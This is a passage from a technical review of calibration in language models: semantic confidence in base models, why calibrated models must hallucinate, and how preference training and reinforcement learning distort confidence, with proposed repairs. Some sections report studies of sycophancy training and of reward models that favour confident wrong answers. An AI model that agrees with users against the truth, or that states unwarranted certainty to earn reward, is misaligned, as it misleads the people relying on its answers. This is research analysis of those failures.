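| Rome | "Rome" (7), "It's Rome" (3) | 10 | 20% |
| Berlin | "Berlin" (5) | 5 | 10% |

The semantic confidence is 70%, although the most common wording makes up only 40% of the answers. The largest group counts as the model's answer, so here the model is right. Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration in the usual way, by comparing confidence with accuracy over many questions. This measure leaves out the smaller groups, so a calibrated model could still give Rome too much probability and Berlin too little.

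Grouping answers by meaning introduces some error. Nakkiran and colleagues use a post-trained model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to group trivia answers. If that model put "New York" and "New York City" in different groups, the measured confidence would be too low. Small samples make it too high. If a model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.1% each, the largest group in a sample of 50 is still at least 2% of the sample.

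### An easy way to lower the loss

Pretraining lowers the loss by making the text that actually occurs more probable. Suppose that on all the questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Its confidence would fall to 60%, and its loss would change as follows:

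| Correct answer | Share of questions | Probability of the correct text | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's top answer | 60% | × 0.86 | +0.22 bits |
| Something else | 40% | × 1.33 | −0.42 bits |

On average the model saves about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should not leave so easy a gain unused.

They make this precise by considering every such adjustment. Let $c_x$ be the semantic confidence on question $x$, and let $\tau$ be any function that turns a confidence into a number between −1 and 1. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^{\tau(c_x)}$ and rescales. In the example, $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$. A model is locally loss-optimal if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its average loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in semantic confidence if and only if it is locally loss-optimal.

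The proof looks at what happens when the model applies only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of an adjustment. Let $r_x$ be 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c_x)\,(c_x - r_x)\bigr]$$

If the model is calibrated, $c_x$ and $r_x$ have the same average at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero for every $\tau$. The loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, so a larger adjustment can't lower the loss either. If the model is overconfident at 70%, a negative $\tau(0.7)$ makes the rate negative, so a small adjustment in that direction lowers the loss.

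The gain from correcting a model's confidence shrinks roughly with the square of the error. If the model in the example were right 68% of the time instead of 60%, the correction would save only about 0.001 bits per question. Pretraining should therefore remove large errors in confidence much more reliably than small ones.

The link between calibration and local optimality comes from earlier work on classifiers, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). A model that predicted the true probabilities would be calibrated, but real models don't predict them exactly. The paper replaces this condition with the requirement that no simple adjustment would lower the loss.

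### Knowing the answer before writing it

The adjustment concerns whole answers, but the model produces them one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the first token. The right change is to multiply each token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and rescale, where $g$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model writes that token next. With $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, the first token "Paris" always leads to a Paris answer ($g = 1$), so its factor is 0.64. If "It's" leads to Paris nine times in ten, its factor is 0.68. "Rome" never does, so its factor is 1.

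The model therefore needs its semantic confidence before it writes anything, because that determines $\tau$. It also needs to know where each possible next token is likely to lead. "Know" has a thin meaning here: a small addition to the network could compute the number. The whole argument has four steps, with different degrees of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If the model knows which answers it is likely to give, the adjustment is simple to compute. | Proved, for a small circuit added to the model |
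| If the adjustment is simple to compute, it is easy to learn. | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused. | Assumed, with partial support from a theorem about slightly larger networks |
| If no adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated. | Proved, in both directions |

The third step is plausible because it doesn't require pretraining to find the best possible model. It may also explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident when base language models are not. Classifier developers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise, whereas language model developers watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

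### Direct answers and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, the school maths problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level maths
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

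The solved examples in the prompt led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought).

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Wording mattered little, as the theory predicts. The theory also covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but not preference training. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B is consistent with this.

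Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration of direct answers did not improve with capability. They used accuracy to measure capability because developers rarely publish details of training. By contrast, larger Anthropic models were better calibrated on questions with lettered options. A small model can be calibrated on open questions even if it can't answer many of them. If it spreads its guesses on those questions over many different answers, its confidence is low, and so is its accuracy.

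Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on maths. The results for three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical. The figures are a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE):

| Base model | Direct answers | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.017–0.018 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017–0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.024–0.030 | 0.202 |

Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem whose answer is 72. It reaches 72 in 30 of them, and in the other 20 it makes different mistakes and reaches various other numbers. Its semantic confidence in 72 is 60%. But if wrong solutions rarely agree with one another, the most common answer to problems like this will be right almost every time. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where weak majorities were nearly always correct.

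The model could lower its loss by making 72 more likely. But to do this from the first token, it would have to predict that its reasoning would lead to 72, and it usually can't do that before it has done the reasoning. Chain-of-thought is useful because it lets a model reach answers it could not give immediately, but for the same reason, the theory gives no grounds to expect calibration when a model uses it. The theory also does not predict whether confidence will be too low or too high. Here it was too low because the errors were scattered.

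### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how well models can predict their own answers. The test doesn't need the correct answers, because it concerns only what the model itself will say. They ran it on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and keep only the final answers.
2. Freeze the model and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights.
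3. Train the adapter to produce those final answers immediately after the question, with no reasoning in between.
4. On 2,000 new questions, compare the adapter's distribution of answers with the model's own.

They compared the distributions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(b)}{q(b)}$$

Here $\pi(b)$ is the share of the model's responses that give answer $b$, and $q(b)$ is the adapter's probability for it. For the question about France, an adapter that predicted 60% Paris, 30% Rome and 10% Berlin would have a divergence of 0.04 bits. One that predicted 20% Paris, 40% Rome and 40% Berlin would have a divergence of 0.87 bits.

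Across the 15 combinations of five model sizes and three answer styles, the model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted its answers well. The combinations with high divergence and high calibration error were the chain-of-thought ones and the smallest model answering in full sentences.

This supports the theory, but with only 15 points from one model family and one dataset. The correlation could also arise because chain-of-thought makes answers harder to predict and separately harms calibration. The smallest model's sentences are more informative because they involve no reasoning, and the model was still badly calibrated when its answers were hard to predict. They are also an exception to the finding that size makes no difference. A better test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping style and model fixed.

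### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues tested a similar measure on much longer answers. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote 685,000 responses to science and maths questions. The average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers drew ten responses to each prompt and took the share that reached the same conclusion. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately, so the conclusion was whether that option was right.

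The more responses shared a conclusion, the more often it was correct, even on the hardest questions. The other measures did badly. The confidence that models stated as a percentage was usually high whether or not the answer was right, and P(True) had the same problem. A third method, claim-conditioned probability, multiplies the confidences of individual tokens, so almost any long answer scores near zero. A 1,000-token response with 99% confidence in each token scores 0.004%.

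Müller and colleagues conclude that semantic calibration persists through long reasoning, which seems to contradict the maths results above. Some of the disagreement may come from one of their main statistics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. If answers given with 20%, 40% and 60% confidence are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, the correlation is perfect, although the model is always underconfident by 30 points. Models with the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found could therefore score well on this measure. This may not be the whole explanation, since Müller and colleagues also describe their calibration plots as well aligned.

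The long-answer experiment included no base models, because they could not follow the task well enough. The results are good evidence that agreement between samples is a practical guide to whether an answer is right. They do not support the claim that pretraining is the cause, because the theory does not predict calibration after preference training or in long reasoning.

### Calibration relative to the training text

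Agreement between samples is misleading when a model keeps making the same mistake. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this but found no sign that it was a systematic problem on their questions. It would matter more on questions that involve common misconceptions, where the theory of semantic calibration doesn't rule it out.

The theory requires that a model can predict its own answers, whether or not they are true. A model whose training data didn't include a certain pianist's birthday may still predict perfectly that it will name dates at random. It then meets the theory's condition, and it is calibrated if it is right about as rarely as its low confidence implies. Like the forecaster who always says 50%, such a model shows no truth tracking unless its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

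However, "right" here means matching the data used to compute the loss. Suppose 80% of the web pages that explain what happens if you smash a mirror say that it brings seven years of bad luck. A model that gives this answer in 80% of its samples is perfectly calibrated to the web pages, but it is 80% confident in a falsehood. The theory, like Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, therefore doesn't distinguish common answers from true ones. The two mostly coincide in maths and trivia, the subjects of all four datasets.

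Nakkiran and colleagues accept that TruthfulQA might behave differently, because it doesn't resemble the training data in the way the theory requires, but they did not test it. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since one could explain away poor calibration on any dataset by saying that the questions were too unlike the training text. An independent measure of how closely a dataset resembles the training text would help prevent this.

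Even on ordinary questions, a model that is calibrated on the training text as a whole could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on maths, with the two errors cancelling out. To correct both, it has to tell trivia questions from maths problems, which is easy. Correcting its confidence separately on questions about popular misconceptions would be much harder, because the training text often gives the popular answer.

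### Why a calibrated base model must make errors

A calibrated model can still produce many false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model must produce false statements on some subjects, even if its training text contains no errors.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Suppose the training text has ten sentences that give someone's birthday. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about little-known people who appear only once each. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new sentences from the same source will be about people not yet mentioned. His estimate is the share of sentences about people who appear only once, which here is 20%, though ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate. A model that imitates the source well will also write about new people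 about 20% of the time. It can only guess their birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about 199 of every 1,000 birthdays it writes will be false.

The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer imitate the source. Kalai and colleagues express this trade-off as a lower bound on the error rate:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

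$V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The bound uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The term $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{IIV}}$, for "Is-It-Valid", is how often this classifier is wrong on a test set that is half valid statements from the training source and half random errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model and the source produce statements that the classifier accepts.

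Take one person whose birthday is missing from the training data. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. The source always states the date. Here are two possible models:

| Model | Classifier error | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates the same probability | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0% |

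The second model makes no errors, but it is as miscalibrated as $\delta$ allows. Pretraining discourages this because, if $\delta$ is not zero, the model can lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down. Training that calibrates whole answers therefore also makes a base model guess.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem gives a lower minimum error rate when there is less data. For a calibrated model, the minimum is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

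An earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of that paper's bounds becomes trivial once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of facts missing from it, unless one also makes an assumption about how probable the missing facts are.

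The argument applies to arbitrary facts that the training text mentions rarely or never. It does not predict spelling errors, because spelling follows patterns, or errors about Einstein's birthday, because the text mentions it often. It also does not show that every system must make errors. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make one. Because real training text contains falsehoods, a base model will probably make more errors than the bound requires.

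Repeated sampling can expose these guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. One of those answers alone would not have shown that the model was guessing.

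## What preference training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU questions before and after post-training, then plotted the probability the model assigned to each lettered option against how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The two versions did equally well on average on a set of multiple-choice exams, so the model's confidence became less reliable without its answers getting worse.

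Kadavath and colleagues had already found that Anthropic's RLHF models were poorly calibrated, and they largely fixed this by applying a single temperature of 2.5. Applying a temperature $T$ means dividing each option's log probability by $T$, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. With $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 76% and 24%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

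OpenAI's comparison is still unusual, since the newer public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked give no calibration figures. The best substitutes are open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the post-trained versions of the six base models whose calibration they had measured on MMLU. They prompted each post-trained model in two ways, with the plain text they had given the base model and with the chat format it was trained to use:

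| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained (plain) | ECE, post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
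| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Post-training alone added 13.1 percentage points to the average ECE, and the chat format added another 2.7, so the format is not the main cause. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B is close to the worst possible case. It is right 58% of the time, and a model that gave 100% to every answer it chose would have an ECE of 0.42 at that accuracy. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 would then be impossible, so these figures probably count only the chosen answer.)

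### How a reward changes confidence

In preference training by reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward $r(x, y)$ for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. It also pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_0$. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The probabilities that maximize the reward minus the penalty are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

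where $Z(x)$ makes them add up to 1. DPO aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows which way it pushes.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%. The reward for A is higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. A's probability is multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ relative to B's, so it becomes

$$\frac{0.70 \times 7.39}{0.70 \times 7.39 + 0.30} \approx 0.95$$

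Suppose the model was calibrated on many questions like this one, and the reward always favours the answer that looks more plausible, whether or not it is right. The model's top answer never changes, so its accuracy stays at 70% while its confidence rises to 95%.

If the reward instead followed the truth, it would favour B on the 30% of questions where A is wrong and raise B's probability from 30% to 76%. The model would then get every question right with an average confidence of 89%, so it would be underconfident. The formula alone therefore does not imply overconfidence, which arises when the reward makes the model more confident in its answers without making them more accurate.

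This also helps to explain when one temperature can repair the damage. In the table below, the middle column gives the top answer the same advantage in reward on every question, as in the example. In the last column, the advantage is proportional to the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, as it might be if the reward model found the same answers plausible as the base model did:

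| Confidence before | Same advantage every time | Proportional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 73% |
| 70% | 95% | 89% |
| 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 99.6% |

A temperature of 2.5 restores the original confidence throughout the last column. No single temperature does this for the middle column, where the 60% answers would need 5.9 and the 90% answers 1.9. Kadavath and colleagues succeeded with one temperature, which suggests that RLHF had mostly stretched the differences their models already had.

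Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues review research in which real reward models tended to score confident responses more highly, even when those responses were wrong. This would teach a model to sound sure, but it explains the probabilities of lettered options less directly, since a letter can't be worded confidently or hesitantly.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that also applies when models answer with a letter. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would favour it by 70 to 30. Models trained with RLHF or DPO often favour it far more strongly, which researchers call preference collapse. DPO's loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency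 to favour one response too strongly carries over to multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, but their evidence is mainly that four finished models were overconfident, which other explanations also predict. They also chose those four for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

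Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which stage of post-training harmed calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separates the stages by comparing the Mistral-7B base model with two Zephyr models built on it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues measured each model's semantic confidence against its accuracy. The base model and the model with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

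They attribute the difference to the loss function. In their theory of semantic calibration, the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning penalizes overconfidence. DPO's loss does not, because it depends only on which of two responses people preferred.

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the LLaMA-7B base model on instructions and then applied RLHF. They measured calibration at predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, but RLHF did not make it significantly worse still, even after three passes through the data.

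Zhu and colleagues found that training on Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than training on an equally large sample of OpenAssistant conversations, which volunteers wrote. They suspect that Alpaca's responses are too similar to one another. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its calibration worsened quickly with further passes. Calibration worsened much less with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

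These results are compatible with the Zephyr comparison. Cross-entropy gives calibration only on text like the training data, and only if training stops before the model overfits. A model trained three times on the same few thousand instructions can become overconfident on them and carry that overconfidence over to exam questions. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for RLHF, which limits how much training can change the model, and they started from the Alpaca model, whose calibration was already damaged. Their RLHF result is therefore weak evidence that preference training is generally harmless to calibration. But the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can weaken calibration on its own, so we can't simply attribute the GPT-4 result to reinforcement learning.

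### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, could make calibration worse if it changed how likely the model thought each answer was. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B to agree with false claims. A response earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more. As a control, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy of the model on correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. All the versions then answered 1,000 MMLU questions:

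| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned on trivia | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE rose by 0.006, which is well within the margin of error ($p = 0.38$), as Sahoo acknowledges. The training may have been too weak to have much effect, because the original model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. That suggests it had already gone through post-training, although the paper also calls its weights "raw pretrained". The MMLU questions also did not include a user's opinion, so the experiment tested only whether rewarding agreement affects confidence when there is no opinion to agree with. A sycophantic model might still become much too sure of a wrong answer after a user endorses it.

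### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a better reward, based on whether the final answer is right. It could still encourage overconfidence, because if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on Kalai and colleagues, make this point about benchmarks, most of which score answers the same way.

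Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. This method samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The starting model was apparently the post-trained version with its long reasoning mode switched off, so this is not a comparison with a base model. They tested it on five sets of maths problems, including the AMC and AIME competitions, and averaged the results:

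| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that this training makes overconfidence worse, even though ECE fell on both measures. They point out that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises. A model that is always 95% confident has an ECE of 0.46 when 49% of its answers are right and 0.35 when 60% are. They therefore also measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in only the bins where confidence was too high. With token probabilities, that gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Average confidence on AIME 2024 also rose, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but these values are too high to fit the ECEs reported for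 the same competition, so the team must have measured confidence differently.

The model was therefore better calibrated overall but further off on the answers where it was overconfident. The drop in AUROC is more worrying, because better accuracy can lower ECE but can't lower AUROC in the same way. After training, the model's stated confidence was slightly less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and hardly better than guessing.

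Ma and colleagues also try to prove that rewarding only correctness forces a model to put all its probability on a single response. This claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same reward. But the reward also gives a model no reason to keep its probabilities spread out. A model that is always sure and always right on problems like those in training is calibrated on them, but on harder or unfamiliar problems it may remain confident while becoming less accurate.

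### When tuned models look better calibrated

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence that models trained with human feedback state in words or numbers is better calibrated than their token probabilities. The study mostly used closed models whose developers have not released a base version, and it compared two measures of confidence in the same model, so it doesn't show that post-training improved either one. The result is what one would expect if preference training distorted the token probabilities and the model learned separately to describe its confidence.

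The advantage of stated confidence also depends on the test. In the maths results above, stated confidence did worse than token probabilities both before and after training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found ECEs of 0.41 to 0.71 when they asked post-trained models for a percentage in the chat format, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 when they used the same models' probabilities for the answer letters.

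The high calibration error is partly due to the test's design. Each of the four options appeared in turn in the model's own previous message, followed by a question about how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that always says 95% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.70. A test limited to the answer the model chose is easier, because that answer is right more often. If it is right 75% of the time, a model that always says 95% has an ECE of only 0.20.

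The position of the answer in the conversation matters too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test with the answer in the user's message, and the models' confidence in the same answers fell:

| Measure | Extra confidence when the answer is the model's own | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.179 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.261 |

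They call this an ownership bias. The model had not written most of these answers. The experimenters had put them in its message, so it was responding to the format of the conversation. Moving the answer to the user's message therefore improves calibration without any training. This may work partly through the reverse of sycophancy, if the model is more willing to doubt a user than itself.

*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems was 0.65 in the base model and 0.28 in the post-trained one. This is weak evidence that post-training improves calibration, because it comes from one small model and one author, and the paper does not explain how it measured confidence for these figures. If both versions had always given 90% confidence, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 62% would have produced exactly these ECEs. The base model would also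 have been at a disadvantage if Cataneo asked it to state its confidence, because base models do this badly.

A claim that post-training improves or harms calibration therefore means little without the measure, the prompt and the accuracy. Measuring confidence depends least on skill at following instructions when questions have lettered options. In that format, the comparisons of base models with finished assistants consistently show harm, from 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B.

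### Repairs

Temperature is the simplest repair because it changes only one number. Xiao and colleagues compared it with what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. In its basic form, this is supervised fine-tuning of the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their right answers. They tested both repairs on new questions from the same sources and on science questions from another dataset, ARC-Challenge:

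| Model | Preference training | ECE before | With temperature | With fine-tuning | ARC: before | ARC: temperature | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | DPO | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | RLHF | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

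Fine-tuning improved calibration more than temperature scaling did on familiar kinds of question. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling worked about as well as fine-tuning or better for two of the models, but much less well for the others. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the familiar kinds of question and hardly changed how often the models favoured the responses people preferred. Evidently, these models could be calibrated much better without becoming less accurate or less helpful.

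When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on the familiar questions rose by 17 to 23 points, but calibration got worse. Even with a penalty for miscalibration, ECE was 0.05 to 0.10, higher than after the basic version. They argue that a model can't be perfectly calibrated beyond a certain accuracy, though they can't yet say what that accuracy is for a given model.

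The base model can also help recalibrate its post-trained version, as in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). The paper's analysis assumes that post-training stretches a model's scores by different amounts on different questions. If so, no single temperature is right for every question, as in the middle column of the earlier table.

Another approach is to change the reward so that it also scores confidence. The model states a percentage after its answer and earns more if the percentage is accurate. The details matter. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 70% of the time, and its penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

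| Stated confidence | Average penalty, distance | Average penalty, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a model has a 70% chance of being right, penalising the plain distance between its stated confidence and the outcome rewards it for claiming certainty, while penalising the squared distance, which is the Brier score, rewards it for saying 70%. RLCR subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. In Ma and colleagues' maths tests, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.139 with RLCR and 0.372 with ordinary GRPO. But accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR, compared with 60.4% with GRPO when the model did not have to state its confidence.

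Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to a conflict between the two goals. If a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, training that makes right answers more probable also tends to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the reward for correctness only to the solution tokens and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. That separate reward uses the plain distance, but it compares the stated confidence partly with the share of the model's sampled solutions that were right, which reduces the incentive to claim certainty. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128.

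### Distorted or lost?

The success of temperature scaling suggests that preference training distorts a base model's confidence without destroying the original signal. A temperature is a single number fitted to a whole dataset, so it carries almost no information about any particular question and could not restore a signal that had disappeared. But a lower ECE doesn't prove that the signal survived, because ECE doesn't measure whether confidence is still higher on right answers. AUROC does, but Xiao and colleagues don't report it.

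The Brier scores from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues help to fill this gap. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its chosen answer is right, its Brier score is at least $a(1-a) + \mathrm{ECE}^2$, where $a$ is its accuracy. A score below that minimum means that its confidence still carries information:

| Model | Version | Minimum if uninformative | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 0.195 | 0.123 |
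| Llama 3.1 70B | Post-trained, chat | 0.176 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 0.254 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Post-trained, chat | 0.421 | 0.416 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal clearly survived post-training, although the margin is about half what it was. In Gemma 3 4B, almost no signal is visible after post-training, but it may still be there, because a Brier score hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.99%. A temperature of 2.5 would turn those two values into 86% and 97.5%, so the difference could still be useful if it is related to which answers are right.

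Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also left much of the signal intact. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC of token probabilities fell only from 0.796 to 0.749. On AIME 2024, the trained model's token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.736, while a small classifier fitted to statistics of the generated tokens reached only 0.642. Ma and colleagues argue from the classifier's poor result that the training badly distorts the model's internal representations. But the classifier failed to use information that was still available, so its result is weak evidence about what the model represents internally.

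## What post-training does to truth directions

Preference training often makes a base model's probabilities less reliable, but it could leave the model's truth direction unchanged. Post-training could also rotate the direction, so that a probe fitted to the base model stops working, or make true and false statements harder to separate along any direction. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by probing a base model and the post-trained models built on it.

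### Swapping probes between models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a version with supervised fine-tuning only. Each prompt gave four simple statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new one for the model to label. Du and colleagues computed each model's difference-of-means direction from the activations at the last token, just before the model's answer.

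The three directions had high cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so chance can't explain the similarity. Comparing the directions makes sense because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

They then swapped the probes. In each test, they fitted a probe to five topics in one model and used it to classify statements on a sixth topic, sometimes in another model:

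| Test topic | Base probe, base model | Instruct probe, Instruct model | Base probe, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

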